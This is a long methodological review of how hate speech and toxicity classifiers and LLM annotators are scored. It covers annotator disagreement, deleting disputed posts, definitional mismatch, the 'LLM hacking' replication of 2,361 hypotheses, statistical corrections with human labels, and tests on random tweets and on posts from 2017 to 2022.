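In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked how a classifier would score if each annotator's own view counted as correct, instead of the majority's. Some disagreement is a lasting difference of opinion, and some is noise, such as a slip or a momentary change of mind. To separate the two, they estimated each annotator's "primary label" for a post, which is the answer that annotator would give most often if they judged the post repeatedly without remembering earlier answers.

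The main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each judged toxic or not by four to ten people. It also contains about 100,000 repeat labels, in which a person labeled the same comment again. If a person departs from their primary label with probability f, two of their answers will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, r was 29.1%, so f is 17.6%.

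The next step is to remove this noise from the vote. If a share p\* of people have "toxic" as their primary label, and each person has a probability f of giving the other label on any one occasion, the share who say "toxic" is p = p\*(1 − f) + (1 − p\*)f. Rearranging gives p\* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f). With f = 0.176, a 60–40 vote becomes (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65–35. People are therefore less divided than they appear from the vote, but about a third still hold the minority view.

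Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and so would score 100% against majority labels. The table shows its scores against individual people's labels, before and after removing noise.

| Task | Measure | Raw labels | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Precision | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| Toxic comments | Recall | 41.3% | 49.4% |
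| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a photograph | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A recall of 49.4% means about half of the "toxic" judgements concern comments that most people consider harmless. A classifier that gives one answer per comment can't agree with the people who made those judgements without contradicting the majority. People agree far more about the meanings of words, so a single correct label works well when the task is to identify them.

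A real toxicity model's AUC also fell under this standard, from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 83% to 50%, while its precision barely changed. That model is now outdated, but the perfect classifier's scores depend only on the labels, so better models don't change them.

Of these scores, only accuracy is a strict upper limit. The real model's recall was slightly higher than the perfect classifier's, because a model can always raise its recall by flagging more comments. Agreement between annotators does not limit a model's score either, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Suppose three people each give the right answer 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, but a model that is always right would match their majority answer on 90%,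 because the majority is right that often.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. A second way of estimating the noise raised the perfect classifier's AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. Gordon and colleagues also checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times. When they used each person's most common answer as the standard, the method removed only about a quarter of the error that noise had caused in the accuracy figure. Lasting disagreement may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

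### Accuracy on agreed and disputed posts

A simpler approach is to score agreed and disputed posts separately. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, did this for HateXplain, where three people had labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. About half of the test posts had a split vote. They trained one version of BERT on the majority labels, a second on the share of votes for each label, and a third to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately, then averaged the third model's predictions.

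| Training method | All posts | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 |
| Vote shares | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 |
| Separate annotators | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 |

The overall figures are nearly identical, so they do not show the gap. Modelling each annotator separately widened it, mainly because accuracy on disputed offensive posts fell from 45% to 25%. Modelling individual annotators may still be useful, since Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the predictions merges the separate views again and can hide the minority view.

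The scores on disputed posts look better when compared with human accuracy. The correct label for these posts is the one two of the three annotators chose, so an annotator picked at random would be right 67% of the time. A fourth person would probably do worse. The first model's 58% is not far below 67%. Its 20% error rate on the other posts is harder to excuse, because all three annotators agreed on those labels.

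On 29% of disputed posts, the first model gave the outvoted annotator's label. These matches account for about 70% of its errors on those posts. Random errors would match that annotator's label only half the time, because each post has two wrong labels.

Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% had highlighted largely the same words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same language but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places, so careless reading doesn't seem to be the main cause of the split votes. With only three annotators per post, though, the researchers can't rule out noise.

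Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise disagreement over whether a post is hateful or offensive, which accounts for 43% of the disputed test posts. In the other 57%, at least one annotator considered the post normal. Those disputes matter more to a platform deciding whether to act at all.

The model trained on majority labels was also overconfident. When it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* that prompted language models also performed poorly on disputed posts and were overconfident about them.

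Newer models still do worse on texts that people label differently. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science, such as whether a text concerns gun control. The three researchers, all doctoral students, each labelled 100 texts per task. They compared each model with one student at a time and used the other two students' labels to decide whether a text was clear or ambiguous. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, models matched the student they were compared with on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the other seven tasks, they matched on 81% of clear texts and 65% of ambiguous ones.

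Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as labellers. The evidence supports this for average agreement, but not for every group or topic. A model that misses hateful posts about one group can still agree with people as often as people agree with each other, especially if such posts are rare. None of the 14 tasks involved hate speech, and 100 texts per task are too few to reveal such a gap.

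Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts. This can direct human reviewers to difficult posts, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the models share, such as the 26 *HateCheck* sentences that all four of Wang and Song's models misclassified.

### What is lost when researchers delete disputed posts

Researchers often delete disputed posts before scoring a model. On HateXplain, deleting every post with a split vote would raise the first model's accuracy from 69% to 80%.

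Deletion also removes a much larger share of the offensive posts than of the harmless ones. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five people judge each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter, then used these judgements to estimate how votes would split across the 400,000 tweets they had collected. The table shows each outcome as a share of all tweets.

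| Vote | Majority says offensive | Majority says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3.4% | 65.1% |
| 4–1 | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| 3–2 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Total | 11.4% | 88.6% |

Deleting the tweets with 3–2 votes would remove 39% of the offensive tweets but only 9% of the harmless ones. Keeping only the unanimous tweets would remove 70% of the offensive ones and 26% of the harmless ones. Offensive tweets would then make up 5% of the test set instead of 11%, and most of those left would be blatant. Recall on this set would be a poor estimate of recall on the offensive posts a platform receives.

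Easy posts can raise scores even when the hard ones stay in the test set. Leonardelli and colleagues collected new labels for 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, and rescored 81 of its entries. The average F1 was 0.915 on tweets where annotators agreed unanimously, 0.817 where they split 4–1 and 0.656 where they split 3–2. Annotators were unanimous on three quarters of the tweets, which helps explain why most entries had official scores above 0.90.

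Majority labels carry some information even when annotators split 3–2. Leonardelli and colleagues trained one model on the majority labels of 3–2 tweets and another on the same tweets with random labels. The first had an F1 of 0.639 and the second 0.505, which counts against the usual argument for deleting such posts, that their labels are little better than a coin toss. A model trained on the same number of unanimous tweets did better still, at 0.746, so it can make sense to leave disputed posts out of the training data. Removing them from the test data, however, hides how the model handles posts that it will still have to label once a platform uses it.

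### When the model uses a different definition

A model can also score lower because it applies a different definition from the dataset's. "You're all idiots" is toxic if the definition covers any rude comment that might drive people out of a discussion, but it isn't hate speech.

Casanova and colleagues measured this difference for the nine models and six datasets in their memorisation test. They asked each model to describe the concept in its own words, then used text-comparison software to measure how closely the description matched the dataset's definition. When the prompt named the task but didn't define it, a closer match was associated with higher accuracy. The partial correlation, which adjusts for differences in difficulty between datasets, was 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.62. A smaller check on the SemEval stance topics, including abortion, gave 0.30.

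A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy that remains after allowing for the dataset. The comparison needs only a few prompts and no labelled posts, so it is a practical way to shortlist models, but it can't replace a test on labelled posts.

Casanova and colleagues found that adding the dataset's definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Extra instructions or examples corrected just 34.8% of the errors that models made without them. That figure includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, so it doesn't measure the effect of good prompting alone. Prompts corrected fewer of the errors that models made with high confidence, fixing 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence compared with 52% of those made with 60% to 70%.

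New instructions can also turn correct labels into wrong ones. When given a hate speech definition written for tweets, Mistral Small corrected 74% of its errors on the other datasets but got 21% of its previously correct answers wrong. Since it started at about 78% accuracy, it made roughly 160 corrections and 160 new errors per 1,000 posts. Its accuracy score would hardly change, even though it relabelled about a third of the posts.

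Using the wrong definition shifts labels in a predictable direction. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on an identity group, made the models flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The two broadest definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. On comments from Fox News, average accuracy ranged from 62% with a definition of toxicity in gaming to 78% with the definition written for tweets.

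The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, including wrong ones. A deployer that pastes in the wrong policy therefore can't rely on low confidence to reveal the mistake.

The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But newer models can still follow a flawed definition too literally, as Hy4 did when its prompt left out immigration status.

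Clearer rules can help both people and models. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues asked labellers to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, then rewrote the instructions to say what to include, what to exclude and how to handle mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models from 2024 got worse with the longer instructions. The students were labelling the same texts for a second time, so familiarity may explain some of their improvement.

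Gordon is more sceptical about precise definitions, warning in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) that they can lead people to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. A clear rule still helps people agree on whether a post breaks it, even if they disagree about whether the post is offensive. A platform enforcing its policy mainly needs that agreement, but a researcher studying what users find hateful needs to know their actual opinions.

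### What a report should include

Scoring the posts that annotators agree on separately from those they disagree on can show whether low accuracy reflects a weak model or a contested topic. In this invented example, a model is 78% accurate on each of two topics.

| | Agreed posts | Accuracy | Disputed posts | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 400 | 96% | 600 | 66% | 78% |
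| Topic B | 900 | 80% | 100 | 60% | 78% |

On topic A, 204 of the model's 220 errors are on posts that people also disagree about. On topic B, 180 of the 220 errors are on posts with an agreed answer, so the model has a real weakness there that the overall score does not show.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend publishing the labelling instructions and the level of agreement. The instructions should appear word for word, because small omissions can change the labels. Gordon and colleagues suggest reporting disagreement-adjusted scores and dividing them by the perfect classifier's score when comparing tasks.

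Readers also need to know how many people labelled each post. If a quarter of the population would call a post hateful, three randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous 44% of the time, but ten will be only 6% of the time. An evaluator that can't afford ten labels for every post could collect them for a random subset to estimate how many "agreed" posts are disputed.

Labels also depend on who the annotators are. If one annotator in ten belongs to the group that a phrase insults, and only that person recognises the insult, the phrase will be labelled "harmless" with 90% agreement, and a model that labels it insulting will be marked wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target, with fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support, because the work exposes them to abuse. Reporting these annotators' labels separately would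 show where they disagree with the majority.

Researchers who count opinions can report a range instead of choosing one label for every ambiguous text. In the simplest version of Nakamura and colleagues' method, the lower end counts none of the ambiguous texts and the upper end counts all of them. If 300 of 1,000 tweets clearly support legal abortion and another 100 could be read either way, support is between 30% and 40%. A finding that holds across the whole range does not depend on how anyone labels the ambiguous tweets. If it holds at only one end, the choice of model or prompt could decide the result, a problem known as "LLM hacking".

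## Replications of published annotation tasks and the conclusions they change

Researchers who count opinions or hateful posts usually want to compare groups, and the comparison can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. Replication studies can show how often this happens. They have language models relabel texts that people labelled by hand for published research, then compare the two sets of labels task by task. Some also run the same statistical test on both sets to see whether the conclusion changes.

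### GPT-4 on 27 published tasks

Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) ran an early replication, *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, using texts from 11 datasets behind recent journal articles, mostly in political science and psychology. They turned every category into a yes-or-no question, which gave 27 tasks, including finding hate speech on Gab and deciding whether a congressional speech opposed immigration. The human labels were not openly available online, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised them.

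GPT-4's median accuracy was 85%, but its F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 across tasks. Precision and recall were both above 0.7 on eight tasks. On nine others, at least one of them was below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the texts it should have found, was wrong about most of those it flagged, or both. These errors were hard to see from accuracy alone, which never fell below 67%. F1 was 0.26 on one task and 0.81 on another that used the same congressional speeches. The researchers published the precision and recall for each task only as points on a chart, so there is no separate figure for hate speech.

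Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which leads to overcounting. The number of texts a model flags, divided by the number it should flag, equals its recall divided by its precision. A model with the median recall (0.83) and the median precision (0.65) would flag 28% too many texts.

A follow-up, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), compared GPT-4 with versions of BERT trained for each task. When BERT was trained on 250 labelled texts, GPT-4 did better on 18 of 27 tasks. When BERT was trained on 1,000, it did better than GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had that many. Rewriting GPT-4's instructions after studying its errors usually helped only a little.

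The two studies show that performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another, although GPT-4 is now outdated. Neither study repeated the original articles' statistical analyses, so they don't show whether the errors would have changed any finding.

### How unequal errors create a difference

Whether errors change a finding depends on how they are spread across the groups being compared. The share of posts that a model labels hateful is

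measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose 20% of the posts about each of two groups, A and B, are hateful, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts about each group. It catches 90% of the hateful posts about group A but only 82% of those about group B.

- Group A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 19.6%
- Group B: 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 18.0%

The researcher would find more hate against group A, although there is no difference. If the groups have the same number of posts, the model's overall accuracy is 95.6%. The gap in recall is also realistic, since it is about as large as the one Wang and Song found between Hy4's results for women and for other groups.

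Labelling more posts makes the false finding more likely. The difference would be statistically significant about 15% of the time with 1,000 posts per group, and more than 80% of the time with 10,000 per group, a number that language models can label cheaply.

Errors are less harmful when recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both groups. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). With 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.8. These errors can hide a real difference, but they don't create or reverse one as long as the model flags hateful posts more often than harmless ones. Unequal errors can create a difference or reverse it. If the true rate for group B were 21%, the measured rate would be 18.8%, so group B would still appear to receive less hate than group A.

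*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. In a simple comparison of rates between two groups, a model that is 95% accurate on each group can make the measured difference wrong by at most 10 percentage points. But a model that is 95% accurate overall may be less accurate on a small group, so the error can be larger.

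### What happened to 2,361 hypotheses

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how often conclusions change. The researchers used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose.

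They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each one divides a set of texts into two groups and predicts that a label is more common in one of them. For example, Conservative manifestos might contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour manifestos. Baumann and colleagues ran every test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. They distinguished four kinds of error:

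| Error | Result with human labels | Result with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
| Type M (magnitude) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the same direction, but of a different size |

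Type I errors can occur only where the human labels show no difference, and Type II and Type S errors only where they show one. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis, or (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2. Type M errors don't count towards it. The Type M column below shows how far, on average, the model's estimate of a difference was from the human one.

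| Model | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 27% | 35% | 5% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did little better than random labels. Random labels rarely produce false positives because their errors are unrelated to the groups. The models had false positive (Type I) rates of 26% or more, so their errors probably often differ between groups, as in the example above.

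The 31% figure weights all tasks equally. It also weights hypotheses with a real difference the same as those without one. On this measure, the 18 models had an average risk of 38%, but statistics in the paper's appendix imply that only about 18% of the 1.43 million tests gave a wrong result. By the paper's counts for each task, about 65% of the tests come from two tasks, which have 46 and 48 categories, so the 31% figure describes a typical task better than a typical test.

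The risk also varied by task, from 5% for judging whether a joke was funny to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying a politician's party from a tweet or the policy frame of a tweet about content moderation.

A high score on a task did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, models classified essays from 1969, in which 11-year-olds imagined their lives at 25, by whether the child mentioned being a housewife. Some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% (weighted by class size) but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

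Baumann and colleagues also looked for factors that predict a wrong conclusion. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation, so most of the risk remained unpredictable. Of the variation it explained, F1 accounted for 8% and prompt style for less than 1%.

The study found no significant link between the risk and agreement among human labellers. This is weak evidence, because the study had removed the texts that people disagreed about from many of the datasets, and only five of the tasks had measured agreement below 100%.

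A dishonest researcher could try many models and prompts and report only the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Using only the seven best models reduced these figures to 70% and 20%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly commit to their models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination they try.

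### Results for the hate speech and stance tasks

Five of the 37 tasks concern hate speech or stance. The hate speech tasks use tweets that prominent US hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. One stance task is to decide whether a passage from a news article agrees that climate change is a serious concern. The other is to decide whether a tweet supports repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. None of the tasks concerns abortion. The table shows the overall risk of a wrong conclusion for four models.

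| Task | Texts | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, implicit or no hate speech | 9,998 | 56% | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| Type of implicit hate | 6,135 | 57% | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| Target group of implicit hate | 5,475 | 55% | 42% | 38% | 39% |
| Stance on climate change | 1,793 | 46% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| Stance on repealing Section 230 | 557 | 55% | 32% | 22% | 25% |

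GPT-4o was much less reliable for studying which groups are attacked (39% risk) than for studying stance on climate change (23%). It had the lowest average risk of the 18 models, but the cheaper GPT-4o mini had a lower risk on climate change (17%).

Baumann and colleagues reused the labelling tasks from earlier studies but not the studies' own analyses, so these figures don't show that a quarter or a third of published findings about hate speech are wrong. For four of these five tasks, software generated all the hypotheses by splitting the texts at random, by length, or by whether they contained a certain word. For the target-group task, about a fifth of the hypotheses instead used information that came with the original data.

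Comparing texts that contain a keyword with texts that don't may be an especially hard test, because a model that relies on the word to choose its label will make different errors in the two groups. A comparison of male and female authors might be less affected. But posts about different target groups also contain different words, so comparing them could raise the same problem.

### Whether the changed conclusions are only noise

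One objection is that a result can lose significance even when the estimate barely changes. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and model labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a Type II error, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Wrong conclusions were most common near this threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model labels gave a significant result almost 70% of the time.

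Baumann and colleagues tested whether the difference between groups measured with model labels differed significantly from the one measured with human labels. For GPT-4o, it did for 61% of the wrong conclusions and 28% of the correct ones. Around four in ten of its wrong conclusions could therefore be due to noise. Excluding these would reduce its overall risk of a wrong conclusion from 31% to somewhat under 20%, by a rough calculation. But many of the correct conclusions came with a distorted estimate of the difference.

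The second check allowed for the possibility that results based on the human labels were wrong. The researchers estimated the probability that each difference was real, drew 1,000 sets of "true" answers from these probabilities, and recalculated the models' error rates. The overall risk stayed about the same, but Type I errors became more common and Type II and Type S errors became less common. GPT-4o's Type I rate rose from 19.7% to 31.3%, but the size of this increase is uncertain because the main results give the starting rate as 26.3%.

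Another comparison suggests that random errors don't fully explain the wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues created artificial labels with the same F1 scores as the models but with errors placed at random. On several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the artificial ones, as one would expect if the models' errors are concentrated in particular groups.

The study has no second set of human labels for comparison. Two teams of people labelling the same texts would also sometimes reach different conclusions, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the 31% is specific to language models.

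### What newer models change

The 18 models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and there appears to be no replication on this scale with models from 2026. More accurate models should lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but the gains from larger models were already shrinking in the study. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by 14 points, and moving from 8 to 70 billion reduced it by only 5.

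*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models often disagree about the same items. If the models make errors on different texts, two researchers with the same data could reach different conclusions because they chose different models.

A study of a related task shows that the choice of model can still greatly affect results. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), models wrote code to prepare survey data for analysis. The data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced all six regression results that the researchers checked. Errors in the data prepared by the weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, changed an estimated income difference from −£38.64 to +£10.60. That model's code ran without warnings, and the researchers found the errors only by comparing the data with the correct version cell by cell.

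### What human labels can recover, and what they cost

Human labels on a random sample of posts can correct a model's measured rates the same way prediction-powered inference corrects an accuracy estimate. In the two-group example, suppose there are 10,000 posts about each group and people check 500 of each. On average, the correction would add 2 points to group B's rate and 0.4 points to group A's, bringing both to 20% and removing the false difference.

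A drawback of the correction is that it depends on only 500 human labels per group. The table shows the average result and the margin of error for three approaches when the true difference is zero.

| Approach | Average measured difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 1.6 points | ±1.1 |
| Human labels only | 0 | ±5.0 |
| Model labels with correction | 0 | ±2.8 |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise but is centred on the wrong value. Correcting it fixes this but widens the margin of error, so a real difference of two points would be detected only about 30% of the time.

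Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested two published correction methods. Simply replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever these were available left the Type I rate at 30% to 38%. With 100 human labels in a set of 10,000, 99% of the model's labels remain unchanged. One of the correction methods, confidence-driven inference, directs people to the texts a model is most likely to have mislabelled and then adjusts for that selection. It brought the Type I rate down to about 5% with 100 human labels. But both correction methods missed real differences more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points.

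Human labels alone worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, the Type I rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a language model. In the invented example, however, corrected model labels gave a much narrower margin than human labels alone, because the model was accurate on more than 95% of the posts. Adding corrected model labels to human labels helps less when the model is less accurate.

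The test also somewhat favoured human labels. The 1,000 labels came from the same set that determined the correct conclusion, and could make up as much as 70% of that set (56% for stance on climate change). A researcher with a million unlabelled posts would have no such overlap, and could detect only large differences with 1,000 human labels.

Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled sample reduced the overall risk slightly, by about four points, compared with always using GPT-4o.

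Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false discovery would do the most harm, and the uncorrected mixture when missing a real difference would be worse. For researchers who choose a correction, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows how to account for labelling errors in a statistical analysis, with examples in Python and R.

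A researcher can also check directly for the unequal recall that caused the false difference in the example. The check needs about 140 hateful posts about each group for an eight-point gap in recall to be significant at the 5% level. If 20% of posts are hateful, people would have to label about 700 random posts per group to find them.

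## Tests on real posts and on commercial moderation services

On a live platform, far fewer than 20% of posts are hateful, so most dataset makers collect posts that contain slurs or other keywords instead of labelling random ones. As a result, much of the hate in the test set is obvious. Hateful posts without the keywords are left out, so a model's score doesn't drop if it would miss them. The posts can also come from very few people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) points out that one person wrote most of the racist tweets in a well-known early dataset, and that a model could do well on those tweets by learning that person's habits.

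### One day of tweets

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on tweets that had not been selected by keyword. They removed retweets from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, then drew 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 more from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English. Three trained people judged whether each tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

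The researchers tested open-source hate speech classifiers, two small general language models from 2024, and Perspective. For each model, they ranked all posts from most to least suspicious and measured average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each hateful post in the ranking. A model that ranks every hateful post above every harmless one scores 100%. The mean score across models and samples was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on existing datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

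Much of this drop comes from the rarity of hate speech. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of posts that are hateful, which is 69% on the English *HateCheck* and 0.7% on the random tweets. The models' 9.4% is therefore about 13 times the chance score, and the drop doesn't prove that they understand real tweets less well. Still, it shows that a platform could not rely much on their flags. The best model did not reach both a precision and a recall above 50% in any language or country.

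Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much work the models would leave for human moderators. In most samples, reviewing the 1% of tweets that the best model ranked as most likely to be hateful would catch 20% to 40% of all hateful tweets. Catching more than 80% would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day for English.

### Which languages and countries did worst

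The table shows Perspective's average precision. Perspective was the best system on the random tweets in all cases except German, where an open-source model did very slightly better, and Nigeria, where one trained on Nigerian tweets scored higher, at 30.9%.

| Language or country | Existing datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
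| German | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |

The score fell most in Indonesian (54 points) and English (49 points), and hardly at all in French. Someone using only the first column to choose a language for automatic moderation would pick Indonesian, which has one of the lower scores in the second column.

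With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the pattern well, since English has the most data and the lowest score of the European languages. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where existing datasets covered the same kinds of target as the hate in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). In India, for example, 41% of the hateful tweets attacked a religion, a kind of target that Indian datasets cover well. But the correlation rests on only 12 samples, so one or two could account for much of it.

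The clearest mismatch in definitions concerns political groups. The researchers counted attacks on these groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and such attacks made up as much as 66% of the hate in German. In 10 of the 12 samples, political hate was over-represented among the tweets that models missed. Many definitions of hate speech don't protect political groups, so some of these misses reflect a difference in definition.

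The models also confused hate with offensiveness. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and on average they made up about a third of the best model's 50 top-ranked tweets. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech, which models also tend to misclassify in controlled tests.

Comparisons between countries need some care because even a random ranking would score about eight times as high in India as in Kenya. The Kenyan result is also based on only 31 hateful tweets, so a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of 18 points.

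Collecting more hateful tweets would be expensive. The whole project took 720,000 judgements to find about 1,700 of them, or one for about every 400 judgements. In Kenya, each one took nearly 2,000. Most researchers can't afford to collect enough to break results down by both language and target group, so the detailed results in this field still come from selected posts and template sentences.

The study covers one platform on one day, and its models are now old. The two general language models had only 8 billion parameters each, and the study didn't include any platform's private system, which can use user reports and an account's history. Its scores are therefore poor estimates of how well the best current systems perform, but its sampling method would work just as well for testing those systems.

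### Scores from 2017 to 2022

A sample from one day can't show whether models keep up as language changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. The table shows five of the models' F1 for hateful posts.

| Model | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
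|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words. "Gammon", for example, meant a kind of ham before it became a political insult in Britain.

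The published scores suggest a simpler explanation, that hateful posts became rarer in the dataset. Models that called nearly every post harmless had an F1 for harmless posts of about 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 30%. That change lowers the F1 for hateful posts even if a model's error rates stay the same. GPT-4o's scores imply that its recall was about 80% in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. The changed mix of posts accounts for roughly four fifths of its drop in F1. The recall of mT0-large, the researchers' example of decline, also stayed about the same, at just under 50%.

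A second experiment gives better evidence that new language causes errors, because the researchers changed only one word in each of 341 sentences, replacing it with a recently coined word with the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective for 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed their labels for more than 10%.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether a model's rank on a fixed benchmark predicts its rank on the Reddit posts. For the four benchmarks they compared, including *HateCheck* and HateXplain, the rank correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. With only 20 models, every 90% interval includes zero, so the results don't show that models with better benchmark scores do worse on the Reddit posts. A strong positive correlation is unlikely, though, because no interval extends above 0.24.

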